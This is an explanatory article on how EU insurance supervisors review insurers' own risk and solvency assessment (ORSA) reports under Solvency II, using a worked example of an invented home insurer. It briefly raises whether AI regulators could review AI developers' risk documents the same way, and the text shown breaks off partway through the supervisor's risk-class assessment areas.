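# How insurance supervisors use insurers' own risk assessments (ORSA reports), and whether AI regulators could do the same

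## The ORSA and the supervisor's duty to review it

An own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) is an insurer's forward-looking assessment of its risks and the capital it needs to bear them. Insurers in the European Union carry out ORSAs under Solvency II, the Union's common rules for insurance, and each sends the results in a confidential ORSA report to its supervisor, the national authority that oversees it. The supervisor reads the report alongside other evidence to decide how closely to watch the insurer and what it must fix. In exceptional cases, the supervisor orders the insurer to hold more capital after the review. Regulators of advanced AI have begun to receive similar documents, in which the companies that train the most capable models describe the severe risks of those models and their safeguards. How much an AI regulator could do with these documents depends partly on its powers,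 and it may lack some of those that insurance supervisors have.

Solvency II took effect on 1 January 2016, according to LexisNexis' *EU Solvency II*, a practice note for lawyers. The core of Solvency II is a directive, which member states write into national law. National supervisors apply that law, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issues guidelines to make their practice more consistent.

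### What an insurer must hold

An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, sometimes decades later. Its balance sheet therefore includes technical provisions, which are the expected cost of what it owes policyholders, discounted to today, plus a margin for uncertainty. In a bad year, claims exceed the expected cost or the insurer's investments lose value. The insurer's own funds, roughly the excess of its assets over its liabilities, then have to absorb the loss.

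The Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) sets the minimum size of this cushion. It is the smallest amount such that the insurer's own funds have at most a 0.5% chance of falling by more than that amount over the next twelve months. An insurer that just meets its SCR should therefore survive any one-year loss except those expected less than once in 200 years.

Most insurers calculate it with the standard formula, which divides an insurer's risks into modules such as market risk and non-life underwriting risk (the risk that claims on home, motor or liability policies cost more than expected). For each module, the insurer calculates how much it would lose in a severe shock of a size set by law. It then combines the results using correlations, also set by law, because the worst outcomes rarely all happen in the same year. An insurer may instead use an internal model, its own statistical model of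 its risks, if the supervisor approves. A partial internal model replaces only some of the formula's modules.

Insurer A is an invented company that insures homes and small businesses and earns €400 million a year in premiums. It has assets of €1,000 million and liabilities of €700 million, which leaves own funds of €300 million, all of them eligible to cover the requirement. Its underwriting module is €120 million and its market module is €110 million. With a correlation of 0.25 between them, the combined figure is the square root of 120² + 110² + 2 × 0.25 × 120 × 110, or about €182 million. Adding €18 million for operational risk, such as fraud or system failure, brings the SCR to €200 million. Insurer A's solvency ratio, its eligible own funds divided by its SCR, is therefore 150%. A real calculation has more modules and an allowance for tax.

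The Minimum Capital Requirement is a lower threshold than the SCR. It is set to give an insurer an 85% chance of surviving the year, compared with 99.5% for the SCR, and it normally falls between 25% and 45% of the SCR. For Insurer A, suppose it is €70 million. An insurer that drops below its SCR must give the supervisor a recovery plan within two months and has, as a rule, six months to restore its capital. An insurer that drops below the Minimum Capital Requirement has three months before it loses its licence.

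These capital rules make up Pillar 1 of Solvency II. Pillar 3 covers reporting to supervisors and disclosure to the public. Pillar 2 contains the ORSA, the rules on governance and the supervisor's own review. The ORSA exists largely because no formula fits every insurer.

### The three assessments

Article 45 of the Directive, in the *Solvency II consolidated text* (2024), requires every ORSA to assess the insurer's overall solvency needs, its continuous compliance with the capital rules, and how significantly its risk profile differs from the assumptions behind its SCR.

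An insurer's overall solvency needs are its own estimate of the capital and other means it needs to cover its risks, given its business, strategy and board-approved risk limits. Under EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment*, which have applied since 1 January 2016, the insurer quantifies the capital it needs and describes the other means, such as more reinsurance, that it will use to address its material risks, including those it cannot quantify. It looks ahead over the medium or long term and, where appropriate, runs stress tests or scenarios on the risks it has identified. For this assessment, the insurer may value its assets and liabilities differently than Solvency II prescribes, but it must then explain why its method captures its risks better and estimate how much this changes the result.

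In the compliance assessment, the insurer checks whether it will keep meeting its legal requirements between one year-end and the next and throughout its business plan. An insurer with a solvency ratio of 150% in December could still fall short later if it plans to double its sales. EIOPA expects the insurer to project the amount and quality of its own funds, including the effect of bonds that count towards them maturing. The insurer's actuaries also have to advise on whether it will keep calculating its technical provisions properly, and on the uncertainty in that calculation.

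The insurer must also assess whether, and how significantly, its risk profile departs from the assumptions behind the SCR's standard formula. The formula's shocks and correlations describe a typical European insurer, so a company with unusual business can satisfy it while running more risk than the one-in-200 standard allows. Insurers that use internal models must make the same assessment of their models. EIOPA lets the insurer begin with a qualitative analysis and stop there if this points to no significant deviation. This sensibly saves work for a plain motor insurer, but it also lets the company with the most to lose from a calculation make the first decision about whether to do one.

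Suppose Insurer A has many of its insured homes along one river, while the formula assumes a more even spread. Its ORSA report puts overall solvency needs at €240 million, made up of the SCR of €200 million, €30 million for the flood concentration and €10 million for a possible failure of its outsourced claims system. Its business plan projects own funds of €315 million and an SCR of €252 million in three years, so the ratio falls to 125% but stays above the requirement. The report analyses the SCR's assumptions only qualitatively and concludes that Insurer A's deviation from them is not significant, which seems inconsistent with the €30 million for the flood concentration.

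Insurer A is meant to use its figure of €240 million internally. Under Article 45, the ORSA is an integral part of business strategy, and EIOPA expects insurers to use its results in at least capital management, business planning and product design. The figure is not a new legal minimum, because the ORSA is not used to calculate a capital requirement.

Insurers and regulators disagreed from the start about how far a regulator may prescribe the contents of a self-assessment. During EIOPA's 2014 consultation, insurers and their associations objected that the guidelines on documentation, stress testing and valuation went beyond the law. EIOPA answered in its *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) that insurers remain in principle free to choose their methods, but that nobody can plan for future developments without analysing scenarios, some of them highly unfavourable. It told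 smaller companies worried about the burden that an uncomplicated insurer's estimate of its overall solvency needs should not become more complex than its SCR calculation. It also insisted that the ORSA was not a "compliance exercise". This answer is reasonable, but giving insurers more freedom to choose their methods makes their reports harder to compare, even as it lets supervisors see more of how each company thinks.

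### Approval and delivery

The board, which Solvency II calls the "administrative, management or supervisory body", is responsible for the ORSA. EIOPA expects board members to steer the assessment, challenge and approve its results, and approve the company's written policy for conducting ORSAs. The results go to the relevant staff only after the board has approved them. The company keeps a record of each ORSA and writes one report on it for internal use and another for the supervisor. In an insurance group, the parent sends a group report to the group supervisor and, with permission, can combine its subsidiaries' assessments into a single document.

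An insurer performs an ORSA at least once a year, and again without delay after any significant change in its risk profile, such as a large acquisition. It chooses the date of the regular assessment. Under Article 312 of the Commission's Delegated Regulation 2015/35, as originally adopted, it has two weeks after completing an assessment to submit the report. A supervisor with many insurers therefore receives their reports at different points in the year.

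### What the supervisor must review

Article 36 of the Directive requires supervisors to review and evaluate the strategies, processes and reporting procedures that insurers set up to comply with the law. In the *Solvency II consolidated text*, this review covers the insurer's governance, the risks it faces or may face, and "the ability of those undertakings to assess those risks". The last of these matters most for the ORSA. Even if an insurer has enough capital today, the supervisor must still review how it assesses its risks, because it may have arrived at the right amount by luck or by a method that will fail next year.

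The same article requires supervisors to check insurers' compliance with the rules on the system of governance, including the ORSA; technical provisions; capital requirements; investments; the quality and quantity of own funds; and internal models, where insurers use them. Supervisors must also assess the insurer's methods for spotting events that could damage its finances, and its capacity to withstand them. They need monitoring tools that detect financial deterioration, and member states must give them the power to make insurers fix the weaknesses that supervisors find. Supervisors must carry out these reviews regularly, and each sets the minimum frequency and scope according to the nature, scale and complexity of the insurer's business.

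The supervisor therefore reviews the ORSA both to check that the insurer has met its legal obligation and as evidence about everything else on the list. Insurer A could pass the check with a well-documented process and a board that plainly took part, and the supervisor could still learn from the same report about a flood exposure that the SCR does not capture.

Article 36 leaves open how to organise the work. EIOPA's *Guidelines on supervisory review process* divide it into three sub-processes:

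- The risk assessment framework is where the supervisor looks at incoming information, at least at a high level, rates each insurer by the impact of its failure and by its risk, and draws up a supervisory plan.
- In the detailed review, staff follow that plan into the areas of concern, through analysis at their own offices or inspections at the insurer's, and can ask for more data or further analyses.
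- Supervisory measures come last. The supervisor judges how significant the weaknesses are, notifies the insurer in writing of what it must do, and monitors whether it does it.

The supervisor updates the plan based on how well each measure works, and it can revise its view of an insurer at any stage.

The ORSA report is one of many inputs to the supervisor's review. The insurer also submits standardised quantitative templates, a regular narrative report to the supervisor and a public report on its solvency and financial condition. The supervisor has its own past findings, early warning indicators, stress-test results and thematic reviews, which examine one issue across several insurers. Other authorities supply information, including the colleges in which supervisors of a cross-border group work together. EIOPA also lists market data, consumer bodies, technical research and the press as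 sources. The guidelines do not give any of these a fixed weight and leave supervisors to judge how much each should count. Having other sources limits the damage that a self-serving report can do, because a supervisor who doubts Insurer A's account of its flood risk can check it against other figures.

EIOPA's guidelines are not binding law, but supervisors must "make every effort to comply" with them. Within two months of the translated guidelines being issued, each supervisor must tell EIOPA whether it complies or intends to comply, and give reasons if not. EIOPA treats supervisors that don't reply as non-compliant.

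### Which rules apply, and what changes in January 2027

The 42 guidelines on supervisory review that EIOPA issued in 2015 apply until 30 January 2027, when EIOPA's *Revised Guidelines on supervisory review process* (2026), published on 13 February 2026, replace them. The revision adds sections on business model analysis, joint inspections, early intervention, recovery planning and the supervision of conduct towards customers, as well as guidance on cyber and sustainability risks (EIOPA, 2026). The basic design looks stable. EIOPA limited the amendments to those it thought strictly necessary, and its *Consultation Paper on the proposal for revised Guidelines on supervisory review process* (2025) left the three sub-processes and the ORSA report's place among the inputs unchanged.

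The Directive will also change when Directive (EU) 2025/2 takes effect across member states on 30 January 2027, according to the law firm note A&O Shearman's *Solvency II*. The amending text on EUR-Lex changes little in Article 36. Alongside the ORSA, the list of things to review now includes the "fit and proper" requirements, which test the competence and integrity of the people who run an insurer.

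The expanded Article 45 keeps the three assessments and adds an analysis of the wider economy and financial markets, including interest rates, inflation, pandemics and climate change. Insurers must also assess whether they would have enough cash, as distinct from capital, to pay their debts as they fall due under stress. If the supervisor gives reasons, it can also ask how system-wide risks might affect the insurer and how the insurer's own activities might spread risk to others. That last request extends the ORSA beyond the safety of one company's policyholders to the harm the company could do to the wider system. Supervisors will share their findings on these points with the national authorities responsible for financial stability.

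A new Article 45a requires an insurer with material exposure to climate change to analyse at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below two degrees Celsius and one with significantly more. The insurer must repeat the analysis at least every three years.

The Directive itself will now require an ORSA every year. The old text required one only "regularly", and the annual frequency came from EIOPA's guidelines. Small and non-complex insurers, and certain captive insurers (which cover only the risks of their own corporate group), may do one every two years unless the supervisor wants them more often. To count as small, a non-life insurer must, among other things, have no more than €100 million in annual premiums, so Insurer A must still do one every year. A company that uses an internal model never qualifies for the two-year cycle.

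EIOPA is also revising its guidelines on the ORSA itself. Its *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) covers 13 sets of guidelines, including those on the ORSA and on governance. *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary for the Actuarial Association of Europe, counts about 83 proposed deletions among the 294 guidelines in these sets. EIOPA argued that the revised framework makes the deleted guidelines redundant or that insurers already follow them routinely.

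## Reading the report and questioning the insurer

A year after the ORSA report described above, Insurer A sends its supervisor the next one. Its SCR is still €200 million, but its own funds have fallen to €290 million, so its solvency ratio is 145%. The board has now set a floor of 130% for the ratio. It estimates overall solvency needs at €226 million, because the standard formula understates the company's flood risk by €26 million. In its worst scenario, a flood costs €54 million after reinsurance, which leaves own funds of €236 million and a ratio of 118%.

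| | Last year's report | This year's report |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | €200m | €200m |
| Own funds | €300m | €290m |
| Solvency ratio | 150% | 145% |
| Board's floor for the ratio | None given | 130% |
| Extra need for flood risk | €30m | €26m |
| Extra need for failure of the claims system | €10m | None given |
| Overall solvency needs | €240m | €226m |
| Ratio after a severe flood | None given | 118% |

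Insurer A has not broken any capital rule and would still hold more than its SCR after the flood. The supervisor has to judge whether the company understands its risks, and these figures are not enough for that.

EU supervisors share a handbook with a chapter on the ORSA, but EIOPA keeps the chapter confidential and makes only parts of its content public. Outsiders learn how supervisors review ORSAs mainly from EIOPA's guidelines and statements and from the findings that national supervisors publish. Germany's BaFin and the Central Bank of Ireland have published some of the most detailed findings.

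### The first check

EIOPA expects supervisors to take a high-level look at an ORSA report when it arrives. It makes sense for them to check whether all three required assessments are there, whether the board approved them, how old the data are and how far ahead the projections run. The supervisor can also hold the insurer to its own ORSA policy, where EIOPA expects the insurer to set data standards, the timing of the assessment and the frequency of stress tests.

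A check this simple can reveal many problems. By 2017, most German insurers had submitted two or three reports. According to BaFin's *ORSA Reports* (2017), many insurers ran the assessment late in the year using figures from the previous year's accounts, which BaFin thought too old for strategic decisions. Some projected less than three years ahead. Many gave a figure for overall solvency needs without stating the level of safety it was meant to provide, so a reader could not tell whether the money would cover a one-in-200 loss or only a much smaller one. Many also padded their reports with general descriptions of the rules on risk management, which BaFin told them to leave out.

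BaFin had a similar experience with occupational pension institutions, which file own-risk reports under a related regime. According to BaFin's *IORPs* (2022), its staff used a structured template to read the reports of 82 institutions and asked around 90% of them for improvements. Many had misunderstood BaFin's instructions or interpreted them in different ways, so the high rate probably reflects unclear instructions as well as poor work.

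Supervisors don't read every ORSA report in full each year. The International Monetary Fund's *Technical Note on Insurance Regulation and Supervision* (2022) describes Irish practice as of October 2021. The Central Bank of Ireland reviewed the ORSA reports of insurers in its two highest impact categories annually. Smaller insurers submitted less, and staff typically assessed their ORSA templates only when a risk indicator crossed a trigger. This saves a lot of time, but supervisors could miss a small insurer's bad ORSA if none of the insurer's risk indicators crosses a trigger.

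Insurer A's report passes the first check. It is complete, recent and approved by the board, none of which makes the flood estimate right.

### Comparison with the insurer's other documents

The supervisor next compares the report with what the insurer has already told it. The SCR and own funds at the start of the ORSA should match those in the quantitative templates. If they don't, there may be a mistake, or the insurer may have used a different valuation method, which is allowed if it gives reasons. In 2017 BaFin said that it would press harder for those reasons and make insurers change their method if they had none. A match is only limited evidence that the figures are right, because Insurer A prepares both documents from the same records. If it has miscounted the homes near the river, the error will be in both.

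In the regular supervisory report, the insurer describes its business and governance, and the supervisor can compare this description with the one in the ORSA. The report may be out of date, because supervisors can let an insurer file it only once every two or three years.

Supervisors can use an insurer's business plan to check whether its ORSA covers the business it plans to become. Consultants at KPMG (2021) noted that some Irish insurers did not refer to their latest business plan in their ORSA reporting. A supervisor with both documents can spot this quickly. An overly optimistic plan is harder to spot, because an ORSA based on the plan will be consistent with it. In *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* (2018), a presentation to Irish actuaries, EIOPA staff said supervisors should therefore form their own view of an insurer's growth targets, market position and forecasting assumptions.

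Supervisors can also compare some of the forecasts in last year's ORSA report with what happened. The Central Bank of Ireland did this for a sample of insurers during a 2021 review of ORSA reports. Its *Insurance Newsletter* (2021) reports that the insurers tended to overestimate their future SCR and underestimate their future own funds, perhaps because they expected higher sales and lower margins than they got. Both errors are on the cautious side. Few insurers had checked their own old projections, and the Central Bank told them to start.

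Last year, Insurer A projected own funds of €315 million and an SCR of €252 million in three years. Straight-line progress would put them at €305 million and about €217 million by now, a ratio of 140%. Own funds are €15 million below that path, but a supervisor who compared only the ratios would miss the shortfall, because the actual ratio is 145%. The ratio held up only because the planned growth did not happen. With that growth, it would be about 133%, barely above the board's new floor.

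The year-on-year comparison also shows two changes in overall solvency needs. The flood amount has fallen from €30 million to €26 million, and the €10 million for a failure of the outsourced claims system is no longer included. There may be good reasons for both, such as more reinsurance or a second claims provider. But Insurer A could also have lowered the flood amount by subtracting a risk that the standard formula overstates from the flood risk, which the formula understates. BaFin found a number of German insurers "offsetting" risks like this to show that their deviation from the formula was insignificant. It accepts the practice only under strict conditions, and may ignore the offset if the insurer's grounds are not plausible.

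The missing €10 million matters because, according to Mondaq's *Central Bank of Ireland Publishes Latest Insurance Newsletter*, the Central Bank expects the ORSA of an insurer with material outsourcing risk to cover the complete failure of a key provider. A supervisor who read only this year's report could easily miss that Insurer A had once put the risk at €10 million.

### Comparison with other insurers

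Unlike an insurer, a supervisor sees the confidential reports of every insurer in its market, so it can ask why two companies with similar business reach different conclusions. In 2024, EIOPA compared how insurers treated climate change in their ORSAs, covering about 85% of the European market but only about 26% of companies. In several cases, countries with comparable exposures reported different results on whether the risk was material, according to EIOPA's *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025). EIOPA thought that insurers might be using different thresholds and methods, or making different amounts of effort, and that poor data probably contributed. It wanted national supervisors to follow this up.

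EIOPA's finding is a reason to ask questions, but it does not show who is wrong. The published differences are between countries, and EIOPA said it did not yet fully understand their causes.

The same difficulty arises with individual companies. Suppose two competitors insure a similar share of homes along Insurer A's river, and each adds about 20% of its SCR for flood risk, while Insurer A adds 13%. Insurer A may have better reinsurance, or its flood model may underestimate losses. The competitors' agreement doesn't show that their figure is right, since both could have bought the same model from the same vendor. Peer comparison can identify outliers, but sometimes an outlier is the only company that has assessed its risk properly.

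Comparing long documents by hand is slow. The IMF reported that the Central Bank of Ireland was piloting software that extracts words and phrases about emerging risks, such as cyber attacks and climate change, from many ORSA reports at once. The software should find an insurer that never mentions floods, but it is less likely to distinguish an insurer that has analysed its flood risk from one that has only written a lot about it.

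### Tests of the stress scenarios

In a stress test, the insurer works out what a bad event would do to its finances. It usually chooses the event itself, so the supervisor needs to know whether that event could hurt it. BaFin's *How insurers can get stress tests right* (2020) reports that when BaFin spot-checked ORSA reports, its reviewers often could not tell why an insurer had chosen a particular test. Insurers very often changed only one factor at a time, such as share prices or interest rates, and rarely combined a market shock with heavy claims. Many tests had no material effect on the insurer's target figures. Many insurers did not evaluate their results at all, or wrote phrases such as "no material impact" where BaFin wanted an explanation.

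A reverse stress test is supposed to prevent this. The insurer starts from a failure, such as falling below its SCR, and works backwards to the events that would cause it. Insurer A would fall below its SCR after losing more than €90 million, if the SCR stayed the same, so it should use the test to look for events that could cause a loss that large. In its 2021 review, the Central Bank of Ireland found some reverse stress tests that threatened neither the SCR nor the lower Minimum Capital Requirement, so they did not identify what could make the insurer fail.

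The Irish review also found that most insurers relied heavily on their parent groups and that many assumed, without much analysis, that the group would rescue them with money or computer systems. A disaster that hits an insurer may also leave its parent unable to help, and the Central Bank expects insurers to test whether such help would be feasible.

These findings suggest two ways for the supervisor to test Insurer A's figure of 118%. The first is to look at the SCR as well as own funds, as the better German reports did. Insurer A assumes that its SCR stays at €200 million after the flood. If the flood used up its reinsurance and so raised the SCR to €215 million, the ratio would be 110%. The second is to combine shocks. If investments lost €40 million in the same year as the flood, own funds would fall to €196 million, or 98% of the original SCR, and Insurer A would need a recovery plan.

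Supervisors do not expect every company to do all this. BaFin lets an insurer with a low risk profile run a few simple tests, and accepts reverse tests only when the solvency ratio drops below a set threshold. BaFin can also use a check that depends less on the insurer's choices, because supervised companies have to project their results and their ability to bear stress under assumptions that BaFin partly sets. A company that looks strong in its own scenarios but weak in BaFin's needs to explain the difference.

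Even a careful reader can verify only part of the report. Insurer A can show that its arithmetic is right and its scenario severe, but reliable river records do not go back far enough to prove how large a one-in-200-year flood would be. A supervisor may also be no better than the insurer at imagining an event that neither has seen.

### Evidence that the board used the results

The ORSA is supposed to influence decisions, so the supervisor also looks for signs that it did. After reviewing national supervisors' assessments, EIOPA (2017) concluded that most insurers had made good progress with the ORSA but that boards needed to take a more active part and use it more in strategy. BaFin had trouble telling from the reports whether senior managers had taken an active part or used the ORSA in strategy. Many companies stated that they had met the requirement but wrote little about what managers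 had changed or which possible decisions they had tested.

Some Irish insurers attach a record of the ORSA process to their report, covering the board's discussions and challenges, the actions that followed and the opinion of the head of the actuarial function. The Central Bank of Ireland found these records useful. In December 2025, after a review of how well life insurers could withstand disruption, it also said that minutes should show the board discussing and challenging the risks robustly, according to a note by the law firm William Fry, *Central Bank of Ireland Publishes Final Insurance Newsletter for 2025* (2025). William Fry's *Central Bank Publishes First Insurance Newsletter of 2026* (2026) reports that the Central Bank, in its review of climate risk governance, cited a standing item on the board's agenda as an example of good practice.

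Agendas and minutes are easy to check, but an insurer can make them look better without changing anything else. A company secretary who knows that the supervisor wants to see directors challenge the report will write down every challenge. Minutes can also understate the challenge, when directors do their real arguing in a committee and approve the final report in five minutes. Minutes are still worth reading, but better evidence is a decision in which the company gave something up, such as buying extra reinsurance, paying a smaller dividend or not selling a product.

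Insurer A's directors set a floor of 130% and then approved a report in which a flood takes the ratio to 118%. The insurer would need another €24 million of own funds to get back to the floor. The directors may have decided that a temporary breach after a severe flood is acceptable, which is a defensible choice, or they may not have noticed the breach. The report contains no plan for either case.

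### The questions for Insurer A

In its 2018 presentation, EIOPA listed the subjects on which supervisors should have a view, including the difference between the insurer's view of its risks and the standard formula's, and whether it could raise capital or shed risk under stress. For Insurer A, they lead to questions like these:

- Why did own funds fall by €10 million when last year's plan had them rising?
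- Does the old growth plan still stand? It ended with a ratio of 125%, which is now below the floor.
- Why is the floor 130%, and does the board measure it only against the SCR? Own funds are 128% of the company's own estimate of its needs.
- What reduced the extra amount for flood risk to €26 million, and has Insurer A offset any other risk against it?
- Does the company consider a gap of 13% of its SCR significant? If not, why not?
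- What happened to the risk of the claims system failing?
- How did Insurer A arrive at a flood loss of €54 million, and does that assume every reinsurer pays in full?
- Which combination of events would take the ratio below 100%?
- What would the board do at 118%, how long would it take, and would it still be possible just after a flood, when reinsurance is expensive?
- Which decision did the board make differently because of this ORSA?

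Most of these questions have acceptable answers. A company that has done a real assessment should be able to give them without commissioning new work, except perhaps for the question about the combination of events.

### Meetings, letters and further requests

EIOPA asks for "an appropriate level of communication" between the supervisor's staff and the insurer throughout the review, but lets supervisors decide whom to meet and when. For an ORSA, the natural people to meet are the head of risk, the head of the actuarial function and members of the board.

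It makes sense to ask the executives and directors some of the same questions. Insurer A's head of risk should know why the company chose that flood, and its head of actuarial should know how uncertain the loss estimate is. A director should be able to say what the board would do at 118%, but does not need to know the details of the model. If the head of risk answers that question for the directors, the supervisor learns something about the board that it could not have learned from the report. People prepare for these meetings, so follow-up questions tend to be more useful than the ones on the agenda.

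Irish supervisors also examine the ORSA outside its own review. The IMF described a two-year cycle of eleven risk assessments for each high-impact insurer. In the capital assessment, supervisors look at the insurer's solvency target and at whether the ORSA's stress tests are varied and severe enough.

If the answers are not enough, the supervisor can request more, with a reasonable deadline. It might ask Insurer A for the insured value of homes by distance from the river and a rerun of the flood scenario with a fall in investments. During the 2014 consultation on the review guidelines, respondents wanted supervisors to always give reasons for such requests. EIOPA agreed that requests should be justified and that supervisors should document why they need the information, but it refused to add the requirement. It answered in its *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/016 on Guidelines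 on supervisory review* (2014) that supervisors have the power to require any information they deem necessary. Being able to withhold the reason protects a supervisor who does not want to reveal a suspicion too early. In ordinary cases, though, an insurer that knows the reason is more likely to send something useful.

Supervisors give feedback on ORSAs to individual insurers and to the industry as a whole. The Central Bank of Ireland has written to individual insurers, sent letters to the whole industry and published general findings in its newsletter. BaFin published its 2017 findings for the whole German market, told insurers to work out which ones applied to them, and said it would demand improvements from individual companies where necessary. Public findings reach every insurer with little effort, but a letter to one insurer's board is harder to ignore, because the companies with the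 worst reports may assume that public criticism is about somebody else.

When a report has faults, the supervisor can ask for a missing explanation, a corrected version or a better report next year, depending on how serious they are. If Insurer A forgot to explain the €26 million, it can add a few pages. If it cannot explain the figure, it has to redo part of the assessment, because rewriting the report would only hide the problem. The supervisor may then investigate further, including through an on-site inspection, or require a new ORSA outside the normal cycle.

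### The dispute over the COVID-19 statement

Insurers gradually learn from this questioning what supervisors want to read. When EIOPA proposed a statement in 2021 on how ORSAs should deal with the pandemic, it and the industry argued mainly about whether such learning is a good thing.

Insurance Europe, the insurers' association, opposed having any statement. Its *No need for separate COVID-19 supervisory statement for the ORSA* (2021) agreed that insurers should assess the pandemic's effect on their solvency, but said that existing law already covered most of what EIOPA proposed. The association did not regard the pandemic as a new risk, because it worked through risks that insurers already had, such as a fall in share prices. More fundamentally, the association held that the content, methods and level of detail of an ORSA report were "the sole responsibility of the insurer". It argued that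 if EIOPA set general requirements, companies would concentrate on complying with them and pay less attention to other significant risks of their own.

EIOPA went ahead with its supervisory statement because it wanted supervisors in different countries to approach the crisis consistently, and because it thought the pandemic's lasting economic effects made a forward-looking assessment especially useful to boards. Its *Consultation on the Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* described the aim as a balance between keeping the ORSA the company's own exercise and setting clear supervisory expectations.

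The final text, EIOPA's *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021), is close to the industry's position in places. It asks insurers to assess the pandemic's impact on existing risks and identify any additional ones, in almost the same words Insurance Europe had used. Insurers have to build pandemic scenarios only if they conclude that they are or could be materially exposed. But EIOPA expects most insurers to analyse at least three years, and it lists subjects to consider, including lawsuits over what policies cover and the possible loss of government support.

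The sharpest disagreement was about solvency targets like Insurer A's 130%. Insurance Europe objected that an insurer's internal limits have no basis in Solvency II, and that the trigger for action should be a ratio below the SCR. EIOPA kept the reference to these targets. If a scenario takes the ratio below the insurer's own target, the insurer should work out measures to raise the ratio, bearing in mind that some may not be available in a crisis. Insurer A's 118% therefore requires a plan from the board on EIOPA's view, but no action on Insurance Europe's.

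EIOPA seems right. Insurer A chose the 130% floor itself, so asking what happens when the company falls below it does not replace the company's judgement with the supervisor's. However, if supervisors ask awkward questions every time a scenario falls below the floor, an insurer can most easily avoid them by setting a lower one.

Insurance Europe had a better case on whether the statement was needed. EIOPA published it in July 2021, more than a year into the pandemic, and expected most insurers to have included such a scenario already (*Supervisory statement on the ORSA in the context of COVID-19*, 2021). But the German and Irish reviews show that when supervisors say little about content, many reports lack the assumptions a reader needs to check them. Supervisors can require an insurer to explain a scenario and still leave it free to choose which one. Insurance Europe's objection is strongest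 against a list of scenarios that everyone should run, because a list takes away more of that freedom.

### Secrecy and candour

A useful ORSA report contains things that a company would not want to publish. Insurer A has told its supervisor that the legal formula understates its flood risk and that one flood could take it well below its own floor. If this became public, it could frighten customers and investors, and competitors would be glad to know it. Keeping the report confidential prevents most of that harm, so the company has less reason to leave the figures out.

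Supervisors' staff owe a duty of professional secrecy. EIOPA said in its draft rules for joint inspections that this duty covers the non-public information inspectors learn and continues after their work ends. It also expects supervisors to keep the records behind their conclusions confidential. BaFin and the Central Bank of Ireland described the faults they found in ORSA reports without naming the companies. Insurers must discuss the ORSA in their public solvency reports, but EIOPA accepts that they may describe only the process and not the outcome. Insurer A's customers can therefore learn how its board conducts the assessment without seeing the 118%.

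It is hard to know how much more honest secrecy makes ORSA reports. The argument that it does rests on incentives, and the same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking. When a supervisor announces that the reports are improving, the public has to trust the claim.

Keeping the report secret also doesn't protect the insurer from the supervisor, the reader it may fear most. By including the €26 million figure in its report, Insurer A has given the supervisor a starting point for any extra capital it might order. EIOPA advised insurers in 2018, "Don't hide risks, but show how you manage", but this is good advice only if supervisors treat a company that admits a problem better than one they catch hiding it.

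The CRO Forum (2012), a group of insurers' chief risk officers, described the board and senior management, rather than the supervisor, as the report's primary audience. The insurer's internal report may differ from the one it sends to the supervisor, and the differences are worth asking about. Blunt language that the insurer removed from the supervisor's copy may show where the company feels exposed.

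The supervisor's interests can also change what insurers put in their ORSAs. A survey of Irish insurers by the consultancy Milliman (2024) found that nearly 80% of respondents expected their next ORSA to include a scenario on climate transition, the financial risks of moving to a low-carbon economy. Just over 40% expected one on physical climate risk, such as worse floods. Milliman was not surprised that transition scenarios were popular, because the Central Bank of Ireland expects climate risk assessments in the ORSA. Some of these companies might otherwise have ignored climate change, so the pressure may have done good. But if a home insurer like Insurer A included a transition scenario and no flood scenario, it would formally meet the expectation without assessing the danger it faces from floods.

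A supervisor cannot stop insurers from writing their reports with it in mind, but it can ask for evidence that would exist without the report, such as last year's forecasts, the insured values along the river, and the reinsurance contract the board signed after seeing the flood result.

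## How the report shapes the supervisory plan

After questioning Insurer A, the supervisor has to decide how much more time to spend on the company. The supervisor has limited staff, so inspecting one insurer usually means doing less work on another. To decide, it rates each insurer's impact and risk using its risk assessment framework, then writes a supervisory plan.

EIOPA's July 2025 draft of the revised guidelines describes the ratings and the plan in detail. The final version of February 2026 keeps two of the draft's main additions, a minimum level of engagement and an analysis of each insurer's business model, according to the introduction reprinted in the Solvency II Association's *Solvency 2 News, March 2026* (2026). Waine (2026) reports in *Insurance Quarterly Legal And Regulatory Update* that EIOPA changed some of the wording after the consultation but not the overall approach.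 The draft is therefore a good guide to what supervisors will do from January 2027, although exact wording and intervals may differ.

### The impact class

The impact class runs from 1 to 4, with 4 for the insurers whose failure would do the most damage to policyholders and the market. Size usually matters most. A supervisor can measure it by total assets, technical provisions for a life insurer, premiums for a non-life insurer, or the number of policyholders. EIOPA's draft also lists the type of business and the insurer's position in a group. A small company that sells most of a country's liability cover for midwives could therefore get a high class, because its customers would struggle to find another insurer.

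The ORSA report hardly affects this rating, which depends mainly on the insurer's size. Suppose Insurer A's supervisor puts non-life insurers with annual premiums between €250 million and €1 billion in class 3. Insurer A, with €400 million in premiums, is in class 3 however good or bad its report is.

During the 2014 consultation, some respondents objected to the four classes, arguing that a common scale might not be compatible with national law and that each supervisor should choose its own. EIOPA rejected these objections in its *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/016* (2014). It replied that the ratings are part of a supervisor's internal work, unrelated to national law, and that a common scale makes supervision more consistent, above all for groups. But each supervisor still sets its own thresholds, so an insurer in class 4 in a small country might be in class 2 in Germany. EIOPA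 partly addresses this by expecting supervisors who share a cross-border group to be able to explain their ratings to one another.

Under the draft, supervisors update both ratings at least once a year in principle, and sooner after an extraordinary event such as a large merger. They can assess the risks of low-impact insurers less often and in less depth. This saves time, but a small insurer's poor ORSA may take longer to affect its rating.

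### The risk class

The risk class also runs from 1 to 4, and an insurer in class 4 is the least able to withstand its risks. EIOPA expects the supervisor to look first at the risks without protection, and then at how well controls, reinsurance and other measures reduce them. For Insurer A, the supervisor would start with the value of the homes along the river and then count the reinsurance. Otherwise it could overlook how much Insurer A would lose if a reinsurer did not pay.

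The assessment covers five areas, and EIOPA gives examples of what to look at in each:

- **Business and performance:** the lines of business the insurer sells, the growth of its premiums, and its results from underwriting and investment.
- **System of governance:** the role of the board, risk management and internal controls, the competence of the people in key functions, conflicts of interest, the amount of critical work the insurer outsources, and the ORSA.
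- **Risk profile:** underwriting, market, credit, operational and other risks. Indicators include stress-test results, exposure to catastrophes and the credit risk of reinsurers.
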